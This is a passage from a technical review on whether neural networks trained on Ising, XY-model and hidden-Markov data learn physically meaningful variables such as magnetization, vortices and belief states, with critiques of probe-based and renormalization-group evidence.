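This is impressive for three trainable numbers, but the lattices are not samples from the true critical distribution, as Rançon and colleagues acknowledge. The two estimates of η lie on opposite sides of the exact value and differ from each other far more than they do for simulated lattices. The distribution of the magnetization keeps the same shape at every lattice size, as scale invariance requires, but the shape is slightly wrong. The heat capacity grows as a weak power of the lattice's width instead of as its logarithm.

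The method draws spins independently, so it can't reproduce the influence that neighbouring spins in a real Ising lattice still have on each other when all the block spins are known. Adding capacity didn't help much. A network with two layers and 32 channels did about as well on the magnetization as the smaller one, and worse on fluctuations of the energy.

*Exact and Near-Exact Inverse Renormalization Group with Constrained Monte Carlo* (Bachtis, 2026) avoids this limitation without a neural network. The method simulates the fine lattice with its usual energy while constraining it to match the given coarse lattice. If the coarse lattices come from the fixed-point distribution, the fine ones are exact samples. Otherwise, the relative entropy between the generated and true fine distributions can't exceed that between the coarse distributions.

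Bachtis used this method to enlarge three-dimensional lattices from 16 to 128 sites wide. After a brief ordinary simulation to correct small errors, the stability matrix gave y_t = 1.596(10) and y_h = 2.4822(12), which agree with the values for the three-dimensional Ising model. This agreement is an example of universality, because the sites of these lattices carried continuous values rather than the Ising model's spins of ±1.

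### Why many different maps pass

Universality also explains why such different maps give nearly the same exponents. Changing the coarse-graining rule moves the fixed point to different couplings but leaves y_t and y_h unchanged, as long as the coarse lattices remain ordinary critical lattices. Chung and Kao acknowledge that their criterion for choosing weights is arbitrary from an RG point of view. A majority vote, a softened vote with one parameter and a trained 8×8 filter can all give matching exponents, so a match is weak evidence that a network has learned a rich abstraction.

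If the field is the only odd coupling, a map that halves the lattice's width gives the correct magnetic exponent as long as it amplifies the average spin by about 9 per cent. The stability matrix is then a single number, the slope of the best straight line for predicting the original lattice's total magnetization M from the coarse total M′. At the critical temperature, the typical magnetization per spin falls by about 8 per cent each time the lattice's width doubles. For a coarse lattice half as wide to be an ordinary critical lattice, it must therefore have about 9 per cent more magnetization per spin than the original. It has a quarter as many spins, so the correct slope is 4/1.09, or 3.67.

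Decimation does not give the correct exponent. The surviving spins keep their values, so the magnetization per spin stays the same and the slope is close to 4 on a large lattice, which corresponds to y_h = 2 and η = 0. The test can therefore catch a bad map, but 2 is only 7 per cent above the correct y_h of 1.875, so a small error can mean that the map has missed the anomalous dimension η entirely.

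The choice of exponent can hide errors in the same way. For the three-weight network, η from the stability matrix is too high by 13 per cent, but the equivalent y_h of 1.859 is too low by less than 1 per cent.

The same thing happens in percolation, where sites are occupied at random and the question is whether a connected cluster spans the lattice. In *Neural Renormalization Group Flow for Percolation*, Alvez, Camagna and colleagues (2026) trained a network that applies one learned coarse-graining rule at every scale. Its predicted clusters had a fractal dimension of 1.887, half a per cent below the exact value, but the exponent β was 0.179, 29 per cent above the correct value of 0.139.

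The closest estimate of ν was 1.338, compared with the exact value of 4/3, and it came from the network's predicted probability that a lattice percolates. Any sufficiently accurate classifier would reproduce this result, because the true labels already follow the scaling law. The fluctuations of the network's internal variables tell us more about what it learned, and they gave ν = 1.416.

Most neural networks have no exact exponent to compare measurements with. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) applied a stability matrix to the neurons of a network that learned modular addition. They studied grokking, in which a network starts to generalize long after it has memorized its training examples. Because neurons have no positions, the researchers arranged them in a line with strongly coupled neurons close together, then merged adjacent pairs.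 They summarized the couplings in two numbers and fitted the 2×2 matrix to 65 combinations of training time and weight decay.

The resulting exponents agreed with direct measurements from the training runs to within 1 to 10 per cent. But one of the two eigenvalues is −1.62, and no real exponent y makes 2^y negative, so one can get an exponent from it only by ignoring its sign. Two couplings may also be too few. In Chung and Kao's first step, using one coupling term instead of seven lowered the estimate by 8 per cent, an error they could detect because the exact answer was known.

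Checking more than one operator makes the test harder to pass. The RBM patterns that de Mello Koch and colleagues measured had the correct scaling dimension for the spin but not for the energy. A follow-up, *Short sighted deep learning* (de Mello Koch, de Mello Koch and colleagues, 2020), trained RBMs on an Ising model with long-range couplings and found patterns with the wrong scaling dimension for both operators.

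## What networks trained on spin configurations learn

A less demanding test than exponents is to identify which quantity a network uses for an ordinary task, such as naming the phase of a lattice or compressing it. In *Machine Learning of Explicit Order Parameters*, Wetzel and Scherzer (2017) worked out which functions their trained phase classifiers computed. For the Ising model, the function contained the formula for the magnetization or for the energy per site. For SU(2) lattice gauge theory, a model from particle physics, it was the Polyakov loop, an order parameter that is neither linear nor local. According to Manning-Coe and colleagues, Suchsland and Wessel found a year later that Ising classifiers use a mixture of energy and magnetization.

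Both answers are reasonable, because the energy is enough to identify the phase and the magnetization is almost enough. The order in which a network learns the two quantities could be more informative, because RG ranks the magnetization above the energy.

### An autoencoder that learns magnetization first

Weinmann and Klopotek (2026), in *Interpreting learning dynamics of autoencoders*, followed this order through 972 training runs. The networks receive each 16 × 16 lattice as a list of 256 pixels, 0 for down and 1 for up, with no indication of which sites are neighbours. Their narrow middle layer, the bottleneck, holds 1, 8 or 64 numbers. The loss is the mean squared difference between input and output pixels. The 300,000 training lattices come from five temperatures near the transition (2.1, 2.2, 2.27, 2.3 and 2.4).

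The runs cover every combination of three depths (1, 4 or 16 hidden layers in each half), three widths (256, 512 or 1,024 units), the three bottlenecks, three learning rates and three batch sizes. Each combination has two random initializations and two orderings of the data.

Weinmann and Klopotek measure what a network has learned at each scale by averaging the spins in a square patch around every site, in both input and output, and comparing the two averages. They use patches of 3×3, 5×5 and so on, up to the whole lattice. They do the same with a local energy, which they calculate from the differences between neighbouring values because the outputs are continuous.

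A network that outputs the same grey for every pixel of every lattice has a loss of about 0.25, and one that outputs each lattice's average shade has a loss of about 0.10. Most of the shallower networks quickly dropped to about 0.10 and stayed there for a while. Their loss then fell further, except in those with a bottleneck of one number.

One typical run, with four hidden layers in each half and a bottleneck of eight numbers, went through these stages:

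| Training step | Reconstructed lattices | Energy and magnetization of the output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Almost identical for every input | One small cluster |
| 68 | Nearly uniform, with some leftover noise | A straight line, so each fixes the other |
| 681 | Uniform, in the average shade of the input | A curve, so magnetization still fixes energy |
| 1,000 | First boundaries between domains | Energy starts to vary at a given magnetization |
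| 10,000 | Smaller domains | Wider spread, less accurate magnetization |
| 100,000 | Blurred copies of the input | Shape close to that of the training data, energies too low |

The patch averages showed the same sequence in many other runs. Errors were nearly always smaller for larger patches, and the error for the whole lattice was lowest at about the time the loss reached 0.10. In shallower networks with a small bottleneck, the whole-lattice error then rose while errors for small patches kept falling. The energy error began to fall steadily at every patch size only at this stage. Weinmann and Klopotek conclude that the networks learn magnetization first and energy later, as they resolve smaller and smaller domains.

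The networks reproduced the energy poorly. In the run above, the output energies stayed between −512 and about −350, although validation lattices reached 0. A blurred lattice has small differences between neighbours, so its energy comes out too low. With a bottleneck of 64 numbers, the highest output energy rose to about −250. With a bottleneck of eight, the final energy error averaged over runs was larger than that of the untrained network at most depths and widths, except in networks with four hidden layers.

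The bottleneck didn't encode energy separately either. Between roughly steps 100 and 1,000, lattices with similar magnetization lay close together there, and they kept this order when Weinmann and Klopotek repeatedly fed the network's output back in as input. Lattices with similar energy also lay fairly close together during this period, but only because magnetization still determined the output energy. Proxies of this kind also make probe results misleading. Once the network resolved domains, the ordering by energy disappeared. The ordering by magnetization faded too, except with the widest bottleneck.

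The deepest networks often completed neither stage. At the fastest learning rate they settled on a single grey for all lattices, and at the medium rate only some runs reached the next level, at unpredictable times. Weinmann and Klopotek suspect that a rugged loss landscape is the cause. They used none of the common aids for training very deep networks, such as skip connections and normalization, so the stall probably comes from optimisation and has little to do with the Ising model.

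### Relevance or variance

The difference between 0.25 and 0.10 means that the average shade of each lattice accounts for about 60 per cent of all pixel variance, so passing that one number through the bottleneck removes most of the pixel loss. This is a simpler explanation of the result than that these networks learned the more relevant operator first.

An appendix to the study gives a much lower figure, 11 per cent, for the variance that the best one-component linear model can explain. The two figures can't both be right, because passing the average through the bottleneck is a one-component linear model. Theory supports the higher figure. At T_c, the average shade explains a share of pixel variance equal to the average squared magnetization per spin, which is about 0.55 for a lattice of this size.

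The magnetization's lead over other patterns is even larger. Principal components are the directions in which a data set varies most. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, shows that on a lattice where all sites are equivalent, they correspond to waves, and the variance along each is the average squared strength of the wave. The magnetization is the wave of infinite length. On a 16-wide lattice at T_c, it has about 33 times the variance of each of the four next-longest waves. In a linear autoencoder that starts from small weights, gradient descent amplifies each direction at a rate proportional to its variance. This calculation, which doesn't use RG, implies that such a network would find the magnetization long before any other pattern.

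Networks learn the energy late for a related reason. No weighted sum of spins tracks the energy, so the pixel loss never rewards it separately. Accuracy on the energy improves as a by-product when the network reproduces domain boundaries more sharply.

Relevance and variance are hard to separate in Ising data because relevance produces high variance. The correlations of a relevant operator fade slowly with distance, so its values across the lattice rise and fall together and their sum varies a great deal. Doubling the width of a critical lattice multiplies the variance of the total magnetization by 2^(15/4), or about 13.5, compared with 4 for independent spins.

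One result doesn't fit well with either the variance or the relevance explanation. Weinmann and Klopotek split the reconstruction error into the 13 leading principal components and found that the networks learned them mostly at the same time, not in order of variance. If variance determined the order, the networks should have learned the magnetization well before the rest. Longer waves should also have come first if large-scale structure has priority, as the relevance explanation holds. However, the error curves are averages over 12 runs that made their transitions at different times, which may have blurred an order that exists in each run. Curves for single runs would show whether there is one.

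Subtracting 90 per cent of each lattice's average spin from all of its sites would separate the explanations more cleanly. This would cut the variance of the uniform wave to a hundredth of its original value, so at T_c it would have only about a third of the variance of each of the next four waves. The subtraction would lose no information. Because the original spins were ±1, one could calculate the magnetization exactly from the new value at any single site, which makes the magnetization more relevant than before by any measure of long-range information. If an autoencoder still learned the magnetization first, variance could not be the reason, but if it learned the next four waves first, variance would be the better explanation.

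The opposite test would add something with high variance and no relevance, such as a few extra sites that take independent random values of ±15. Each would have a variance of 225, compared with about 140 for the uniform wave at T_c, but would carry no information about the rest of the lattice. A network that prioritizes variance would use its bottleneck to encode these sites first, much as Koch-Janusz and Ringel's small RBMs did with the noise in their dimer data.

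### Grokking and learnability

The choice of training data also determined the result of a 2025 study of grokking. Manning-Coe and colleagues tested whether networks that grok learn different features from networks that learn steadily. They trained the same convolutional network on the same 300 lattices, chosen to favour the energy, and varied only the scale of the initial weights. Multiplying these weights by about three or more turned steady learning into grokking. The networks learned the energy in both cases.

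The timing was less predictable. While the grokking networks were stuck at low test accuracy, the correlation between their units and the energy did not improve in any layer, whereas the relevant features in networks that learned modular addition did improve during the equivalent period. Manning-Coe and colleagues attribute the difference to weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights and dominated this phase of the Ising runs. The correlation with the energy also kept rising well after accuracy had levelled off, so an accuracy curve doesn't show when a variable has formed.

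In *Grokking in the Ising Model*, Hutchison and Yevick (2025) trained a dense network with weight decay to sort lattices into four equal ranges of energy. They interpret grokking as a change from one connected network to a group of sparse subnetworks, with fewer active weights in each successive layer. The last layers pick out global features of each class, which lets the network handle new lattices. Because the labels are energies, the result is evidence about how a network organizes a calculation, but it can't show that networks tend to learn energy rather than other variables.

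Transformers trained to fill in missing spins are not given such a label. In *Attention to Order*, Özönder (2025) generated 100 lattices, each 80 spins wide, at each of 29 temperatures from 1.6 to 20, and trained a separate one-layer transformer with four attention heads for each temperature. Each transformer learned to predict the 6 per cent of spins that were hidden. After five passes through the data, the loss was low for cold lattices and jumped between T = 2.2 and 2.3, where T_c lies. Attention also became more evenly spread across the lattice as the temperature crossed the transition. Özönder proposes this "learnability" as a general way to locate phase transitions without knowing the order parameter.

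The experiment locates the transition but doesn't identify the variable behind it. A network could produce most of this result by guessing that a hidden spin points the same way as the majority. On a large lattice, that guess is right 89 per cent of the time at T = 2.2 and no better than chance above T_c.

The loss above the transition suggests that the transformers did little more than this. Özönder describes it as uniformly high, but a network that had learned to copy a neighbouring spin would do much better at T = 2.5, where neighbours agree 78 per cent of the time, than at T = 20, where they agree only about 52 per cent of the time. Five passes through 100 lattices allow at most 500 updates, which may be too few for a transformer to learn which sites are adjacent. With longer training, the loss might change more gradually with temperature, because agreement between neighbours does not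 jump at T_c.

### A transition without an order parameter

On the Ising lattice, the magnetization is the order parameter, the most relevant operator and the direction of largest variance. In the two-dimensional XY model, the quantity that theory uses to explain the transition is a different one. Each spin is an arrow that can point in any direction θ in the plane, and the energy is

E = −J Σ cos(θ_i − θ_j)

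summed over neighbouring pairs. On an infinite lattice the average arrow is exactly zero at every temperature above zero, because slow, cheap rotations of the arrows across the lattice destroy any common direction. Magnetization therefore can't distinguish two phases.

The model still has a transition, named after John Kosterlitz and David Thouless, at T_KT ≈ 0.893 for J = 1. Correlations between arrows fall off as a power of distance below this temperature and exponentially above it.

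The cause is a kind of defect called a vortex. Going round a square of four neighbouring sites, the angle changes from each site to the next, and these changes, each measured the short way round, usually add up to zero. If they add up to a full positive turn, the square contains a vortex, and if they add up to a full negative turn, it contains an antivortex.

A rough calculation shows why vortices produce a transition. A single vortex on a lattice of width L disturbs arrows everywhere and costs an energy of about πJ ln L. It can sit in about L² places, which gives it an entropy of 2 ln L. Its free energy is therefore

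F ≈ (πJ − 2T) ln L.

At low temperature F is positive and grows with L, so isolated vortices don't occur. A vortex next to an antivortex takes far less energy to create, because their effects cancel at a distance, so vortices appear only in tightly bound pairs. When F changes sign, the pairs separate and the free vortices disorder the arrows.

The formula puts the change at T = πJ/2 ≈ 1.57, which is too high because it leaves out how thermal fluctuations soften the lattice. Physicists correct it by replacing J with the helicity modulus, which measures how strongly the lattice resists a twist. In RG terms, vortices are irrelevant below T_KT, where coarse-graining removes the bound pairs, and relevant above it.

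### Looking for vortices in a classifier

Beach, Golubeva and Melko (2017), in *Machine learning vortices at the Kosterlitz-Thouless transition*, asked whether a network trained only on the arrows and the name of the phase would learn to detect vortices. They simulated lattices from 8 to 64 sites wide, with 1,000 training samples at each of 64 temperatures between 0.1 and 3.0, and labelled each sample as above or below T_KT. They compared a dense network that had one hidden layer of 1,024 units with a convolutional network that had two convolutional layers. They gave each network either the raw angles or the vorticity, a map of the vortices that they had calculated beforehand.

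On raw angles, the dense network classified lattices wider than 48 sites poorly, while the convolutional network became more accurate as lattices grew. To see what the convolutional network relied on, Beach and colleagues examined its estimate of T_KT, the temperature where its output crossed 0.5. Physical estimates from finite lattices approach the true value slowly, with an error proportional to 1/(ln L)², but the network's estimate showed no clear drift with lattice size.

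Beach and colleagues suspected that the network had learned a separate magnetization threshold for each lattice size. The magnetization, which is the length of the average arrow, vanishes only on an infinite lattice. At T_KT it shrinks as L^(−1/8), so a lattice 64 sites wide has 77 per cent of the magnetization of one 8 sites wide. The magnetization falls to half its 64-site value only when the lattice is more than 16,000 sites wide.

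Further evidence came from learning by confusion, a method that relabels all the data as if the transition were at a chosen temperature T*, then trains a new network. If the network depends on a feature that changes at the transition, it should do best when T* is close to the true transition temperature. It also does well when T* is at either end of the range, because nearly all samples then have the same label. On raw angles from the largest lattices, the convolutional network exceeded 98.5 per cent accuracy for every T* below T_KT. Magnetization explains this, because on a finite lattice it falls steadily as the temperature rises, so a magnetization threshold can separate the two labels for any T* in that range.

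When the networks were given vorticity, both estimates of the transition temperature moved towards the true value as expected, although the dense network again did poorly on larger lattices. Mislabelling now produced a peak in accuracy at an intermediate temperature, but at T* ≈ 1 instead of 0.89. Like the peak in the specific heat, it stayed above T_KT at every lattice size. Even with vortices as its only input, the network may have counted them instead of detecting whether pairs had separated.

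### A network built to find vortices

The convolutional network may not have been able to compute vorticity from angles, so Beach and colleagues designed one that could. Its first layer has four small filters, which take the differences in angle around each square. The next step, which is fixed by hand, converts each difference to the equivalent angle between −180° and 180°. A third layer adds the four results, and an ordinary classifier follows.

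They trained three versions of this design. One kept the vortex-detecting weights fixed, another started from those weights but could change them, and the third started from random weights. On lattices less than 16 sites wide, the fixed version had by far the highest loss, so having to use vortices hurt its performance. At a width of about 32, or roughly 1,000 spins, it matched the others, and on larger lattices it did best.

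The histograms of the third layer's output are consistent with this. True vorticity comes in whole turns, so the values should cluster at −1, 0 and 1 if the layer detects vortices. In the version that started from vortex weights, training destroyed these clusters on small lattices but preserved them on lattices 32 or more sites wide. The version that started from random weights did not develop them at any size. Detecting vortices is therefore a stable solution on large lattices, but training from random weights did not reach it.

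In *Machine-Learning Detection of the Berezinskii-Kosterlitz-Thouless Transition and the Second-Order Phase Transition*, Miyajima and Mochizuki (2023) met the same difficulty with the XXZ model, whose arrows can also point out of the plane. A parameter Δ sets how strongly neighbours align in that third direction. The model has an Ising-like transition when Δ is above 1 and a Kosterlitz-Thouless transition when Δ is below 1. At Δ = 0.95, networks that received the bare arrows often missed the transition because they responded more to the growth of magnetization than to the vortices. In earlier work on a model with only eight allowed directions in the plane, the bare arrows had been enough for detection.

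Vorticity worked better. Miyajima and Mochizuki trained a classifier on vortex maps from the XY model, then applied it to maps from the XXZ model. Its estimate of the transition temperature, extrapolated to infinite lattice size, was 0.603, compared with 0.606 from conventional simulation. This close agreement depends heavily on the extrapolation, since the estimate on the largest lattice, 112 sites wide, was 0.584.

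They also trained a network to identify the temperature of each vortex map from 200 possible values, and looked for sudden changes in its output weights as the temperature varied. In the Ising-like case, with arrows as input, there was a single change, at the right temperature. For Δ = 0.95 there were three: one near the transition, one where vortices first appear, and one where their number rises fastest. Picking out the right one required knowing the answer in advance.

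### A failure of the theory, or the right answer for a small lattice

Up to about 1,000 spins, the evidence supports the view that magnetization is the right variable for the lattices these networks were trained on, rather than the view that networks fail to find the variables that physics singles out. RG predicts that magnetization is useless for separating the phases of an infinite lattice, but all the networks were trained on finite lattices. On a small lattice, magnetization differs between the phases, and a network restricted to vortices performs worse.

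Physics-based theories also may not all predict that a network will learn vortices. Vortices explain where the transition lies, but a theory based on long-range information picks out the property of a block that carries the most information about distant blocks. In the low-temperature phase, that property is the direction of the block's arrows. At T_KT, the correlation between arrows falls with distance as r^(−1/4), the same exponent as for Ising spins at T_c. Such a theory would therefore predict that a network learns the magnetization, which the convolutional network seems to have used.

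The labels depend only on temperature, so the energy is sufficient for predicting them, as it is for Ising lattices without a field. On a 64-wide XY lattice at T = 2, the energy determines the temperature to within about 0.06, little more than the spacing between the simulated temperatures. A network that used the energy well would therefore have stayed accurate for false boundaries above T_KT too. In Beach and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on raw angles dipped there, which fits a network that used magnetization better than one that used energy. This is an inference from accuracy, since they did not compare the network's hidden units with either quantity.

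The defence of the networks is weaker above about 1,000 spins, where the fixed vortex detector had the lowest loss. The network with random initial weights could represent that solution but didn't find it. Beach and colleagues note that the fixed version also has fewer weights to train, which may account for part of its advantage. Even so, the randomly initialised network did not learn a physicist's variable that would have helped, which counts against the claim that learners in general converge on such variables. The result doesn't affect RG, which makes no prediction about what gradient descent can find.

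Larger lattices won't remove the shortcut in practice because the magnetization shrinks too slowly. It would work better to change the data by rotating the arrows in each successive column of a lattice slightly more, reaching one full turn across its width. On a 64-wide lattice, each step is less than 6 degrees. The twist removes nearly all of the magnetization from a cold lattice, but it leaves almost every vortex in place and adds on average less than 20J to an energy of several thousand J. A classifier that relies on magnetization would label the twisted lattice as hot, while one that relies on vortices or energy would keep the original label.

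## Sequence models and the statistics that predict the future

The theories assume that the task rewards long-range prediction. Predicting the next symbol of a sequence comes closer to that assumption than labelling the phase of a lattice, which doesn't reward such prediction. For small artificial processes, researchers can calculate exactly both the statistics that matter for the future and the lowest possible loss. The variables that the theories predict can also be much more intricate than a sum of spins, so a network is less likely to match them by accident.

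### Causal states and belief updating

In computational mechanics, the branch of physics that studies the limits of prediction, a causal state is the set of all pasts that give the same probabilities for the future. Many of the test processes are hidden Markov models, which move at random between hidden states and emit a symbol with each move. An observer who knows the model can predict optimally by updating a belief state after every symbol.

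Let η be the belief, written as a row with the probability of each hidden state. For each symbol x there is a table T^(x), whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the observer's new belief is

η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability of seeing x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

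Shai and colleagues illustrate this with a process that emits a 0, a 1 and a random bit, over and over. Its three hidden states correspond to what it will emit next. An observer who joins at an unknown moment gives each state a probability of 1/3. Suppose the first symbol is a 1. If the process was about to emit a 1, this symbol was certain and a random bit comes next, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1 = 1/3. If it was about to emit a random bit, the chance of a 1 was 1/2 and a 0 comes next, so this case contributes 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/6. The contributions add up to 1/2, and dividing each by this total gives a probability of 2/3 for the state that emits a random bit next and 1/3 for the state that emits a 0.

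Now suppose the next symbol is a 0. Either the process was about to emit its fixed 0 (1/3 × 1 = 1/3) or its random bit came out as 0 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3). These probabilities are equal, so the symbol after it is equally likely to be the fixed 1 or the fixed 0.

| Symbols seen | Belief: 0 next | Belief: 1 next | Belief: random bit next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 | Chance that the one after is 0 |
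|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 67% | 67% |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 50% | 25% |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 50% | 100% |

An observer who has seen no symbols, one who has seen 10 and one who has seen 01 all make the same prediction for the next symbol but different predictions for the one after. After at most three symbols, the observer is certain of the hidden state. From then on only three beliefs occur, and these are the causal states of the process.

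### The Mess3 fractal

Mess3, the main process in the 2024 experiment, also has three hidden states, but the observer never becomes certain which state the process is in. Each state has its own symbol, A, B or C. In the version that Shai and colleagues used, the process stays in the same state 90 per cent of the time, and 85 per cent of the time it emits the symbol of the state it arrives in.

After a single A, the observer gives A's state a probability of 85 per cent. A second A raises this to 97 per cent. If the second symbol is B instead, the probabilities become 36 per cent for A's state, 59 per cent for B's and 5 per cent for C's. The sequence BA gives the same figures with A and B exchanged, so the order of the symbols matters.

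The possible beliefs form a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one state. Each symbol maps the triangle into a smaller, distorted copy near one corner, and applying the three maps repeatedly in every order produces a fractal. Optimal prediction requires infinitely many beliefs, even though three states are enough to generate the data.

The transformer had four layers and a residual stream of 64 numbers, the running list of values that every layer reads from and adds to. A linear map from these numbers to the triangle reproduced the fractal, and the result passed the held-out and shuffling controls described earlier. The fit improved as the network's loss approached the optimum.

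Finding the fractal near the output is less surprising than it looks. For this version of Mess3, the update formula implies that the probability that the next symbol is A equals 0.114 plus 0.659 times the belief in A's state, and the same holds for B and C. The correct predictions therefore form a smaller copy of the same fractal, and any network that predicts well has to output it. Apart from a normalization step, the logarithms of these probabilities are a linear function of the final residual stream, so a linear probe only has to approximate a mildly curved function to recover the beliefs. Fitting the same probe to the exact log-probabilities would show how much of the match this explains.

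### Beliefs that the next symbol doesn't reveal

A process called RRXOR gives stronger evidence. It repeatedly emits two random bits, then a third that is 1 if they differ and 0 if they agree. It has five hidden states and 36 belief states, many of which imply the same next-symbol probabilities. No two of its symbols are correlated, so pairwise statistics don't help predict it, whereas sums over pairs of spins are enough to compute the energy of an Ising lattice. The comparison of distances in an earlier section showed that the network's activations still matched the belief states.

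Shai and colleagues could not read the beliefs out of any single layer, though, only out of the activations of all layers joined into one list. The theory allows this, because the last layer only has to supply the next-symbol probabilities and the network can drop other distinctions before that point. But joining the layers gives the probe several times as many inputs, and RRXOR produces only some of the 2,046 strings of up to ten bits. Held-out data and untrained networks are therefore even more important as controls here than for the fractal.

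Shai and colleagues also mention a hand-built transformer that solves RRXOR perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear representation that gradient descent produces is therefore an empirical finding, not a consequence of the theory.

*Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations* (Riechers, Elliott and Shai, 2025) extended the experiment to recurrent networks and to processes with no finite hidden Markov model. One of these, the Bloch Walk, would need infinitely many ordinary hidden states, but a single qubit, the basic unit of quantum memory, can generate it. At most three real numbers describe an observer's belief about a qubit, and two are enough for this process. No finite quantum system can generate another of the processes, the Moon process, but it still has a finite description in a more general theory.

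The networks use no quantum effects, but their activations are real numbers and can represent the coordinates of such a belief as easily as those of an ordinary one. In both transformers and LSTMs (a common type of recurrent network), a linear map from the activations reproduced the predicted geometry for all three processes. Riechers and colleagues also fitted the activations to the beliefs of a simpler model that uses only the last three symbols. When they fitted the predicted beliefs to untrained networks, the errors were high.

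The networks appear to find the smallest set of numbers from which the future can be predicted linearly. No finite network could have succeeded on the Bloch Walk by copying the hidden states of a conventional model. Riechers and colleagues call the representation universal across architectures, and they could read the beliefs from every type of network they tested.

### How attention approximates Bayes' rule

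The update formula is recursive, since each belief depends on the previous one. A transformer's attention layer processes all positions at once and can only add up contributions from earlier symbols. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what such a layer should compute instead. It starts from the long-run probabilities of the hidden states, π, and adds the correction that each earlier symbol would justify if it were the only one seen:

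r = π + Σ_s [P(current state | symbol at position s) − π]

For Mess3, a symbol's correction to the state probabilities is multiplied by 1 − 3x for each step further back the symbol is, where x is the probability of moving to each of the other two states. In one version the researchers trained on, x is 0.15, so the factor is 0.55, and each state emits its own symbol 60 per cent of the time. An A at the current position raises the probability of A's state from 0.333 to 0.6, a correction of 0.267, and an A one step earlier adds 0.55 times as much, or 0.147. Adding these corrections to 0.333 gives 0.747 for two As in a row, close to the 0.735 that Bayes' rule gives. After a long run of As, the sum reaches 0.93, while the true belief levels off at 0.82.

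Single-layer transformers behaved as this formula predicts. Their attention weights fell off exponentially with distance at about the predicted rate, almost regardless of which symbols were in the sequence. The activations just after attention formed a fractal that matched the sums and differed from the belief fractal. The multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of a transformer layer that processes each position separately, then reshaped this fractal into the belief fractal. The activations after attention matched the sums closely when a state emitted its own symbol 20 to 60 per cent of the time, and the match gradually worsened outside this range.

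The formula also predicts when one attention head isn't enough. If x is above 1/3, the process tends to leave its current state, and 1 − 3x is negative. An A one step back is then evidence against being in A's state now, while an A two steps back is evidence for it. Attention weights can't be negative, so a single head can't produce these alternating signs. Piotrowski and colleagues found that transformers with one head represented the beliefs incompletely and made worse predictions. In transformers with two heads, one head handled even distances and the other handled odd distances, and they pushed the belief in opposite directions.

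This is a much harder test than fitting a probe, because the statistics of the data determine the attention pattern in advance. The mapping between RBMs and RG, by contrast, did not determine the weights. The success is limited to one family of processes and very small networks. Piotrowski and colleagues describe what the MLP does but do not derive it, and they note that the correspondence does not hold in detail if the first layer has many heads.

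The result also complicates the search for a predicted variable in a particular layer. Someone looking for the belief geometry just after attention would find the wrong shape. Yet the information must already be there, because the MLP that follows has no access to other positions.

### Walks that must end at a given point

For Mess3, a network that predicts the next symbol well has in effect computed the belief. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers*, by contrast, uses a process in which predicting the next step takes less information than predicting the whole future. A walker starts at the origin of a square grid and takes 20 steps left, right, up or down. It must finish at a set endpoint, and all paths that end there are equally likely. Networks see up to seven steps and predict the next one.

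The study trained separate networks on three versions of the walk. In the first, the walker returns to the origin. In the second, it ends at (−4, 0) or (4, 0) with equal probability. In the third, it returns to the origin but can't enter (±1, 0) or (±3, 0).

In every version, the number of steps taken and the current position are sufficient to predict the rest of the walk. Suppose a walker that has to return to the origin without obstacles is at (2, 0) after six steps, with 14 left. It moves left with probability 16/49, right with 9/49, and up or down with 12/49 each. The order of the first six steps makes no difference.

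The next step alone requires less information. After subtracting the average, the logarithms of the four step probabilities depend on three numbers, which the study calls the effective field. For the return to the origin without obstacles, one of these is always zero and the other two are

q_u = artanh((x + y)/τ) and q_v = artanh((x − y)/τ)

where τ is the number of steps left. At the origin both are zero at any time, so all four steps are equally likely. The longer future still depends on the time. A walker at the origin after two steps has a 28 per cent chance of being back there two steps later, and after six steps the chance is 29 per cent.

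The transformers extracted time and position by averaging the past steps almost uniformly in the attention layer. Each step contributed a direction, with left opposite right and up opposite down, so the average was the walker's displacement divided by the number of steps. After right, right, up and left, for example, this is (0.25, 0.25). Each step also contributed a code for its place in the sequence, and the average of these codes roughly followed the logarithm of the number of steps. This value and the two coordinates of the average direction together determine both time and position.

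Later layers turned them into the effective field. The table gives R² for a linear fit between the three numbers and the activations, tested on combinations of time and position held out from the fit. The ranges cover 12 transformers for each version, each with one or two layers.

| Version of the walk | After attention | After the MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the origin | 0.93–0.99 | 0.71–0.86 |
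| Two possible endpoints | 0.96–0.99 | 0.64–0.81 |
| Return with obstacles | 0.84–0.97 | 0.08–0.75 |

Near the output, a linear probe recovered the effective field almost perfectly. The study acknowledges that this holds almost by construction. The field is a linear function of the network's outputs before they become probabilities, and these are a linear function of the final activations. Any network with accurate predictions would give this result, so the result after attention is the informative one.

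Networks trained on different versions had very similar activations at that stage. CKA between them was 0.95 to 0.97 for the well-trained networks, about as high as between networks trained on the same version. It was at least 0.72 when the comparison included one-layer networks trained with obstacles. CKA dropped sharply after the MLP, for example from 0.82 to 0.43 between the plain return and the one-layer obstacle networks. The networks thus shared a description of the world and then adapted it to their own task.

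This agreement is weaker than it appears because the study averaged the activations over all paths that reach the same position at the same time, both before computing CKA and before measuring how much of the variance the three numbers explain. Averaging removes most of what a layer may still retain about the path itself.

The shared variable is also an average of the inputs, like the magnetization of an Ising lattice. Attention in an untrained transformer is often nearly uniform too, so if the four directions have random codes, a linear probe can recover the average displacement from the average of the codes. Such a network would also retain the share of horizontal steps, which doesn't help predict the future. Placing the codes for opposite directions at opposite poles removes this share, so the arrangement of the codes is better evidence of learning than a probe's ability to recover the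 displacement.

### Distinctions that the next step doesn't need

The obstacles test whether a network keeps more information than it needs to predict the next step. They create three positions, (−2, 0), (0, 0) and (2, 0), that share next-step probabilities but lead to different futures. As reported earlier, the transformers represented these positions separately. The averaging mechanism explains this, because merging the positions would take extra computation. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* adds that most of the compression has already happened by then, because the attention layer discards the order of the steps.

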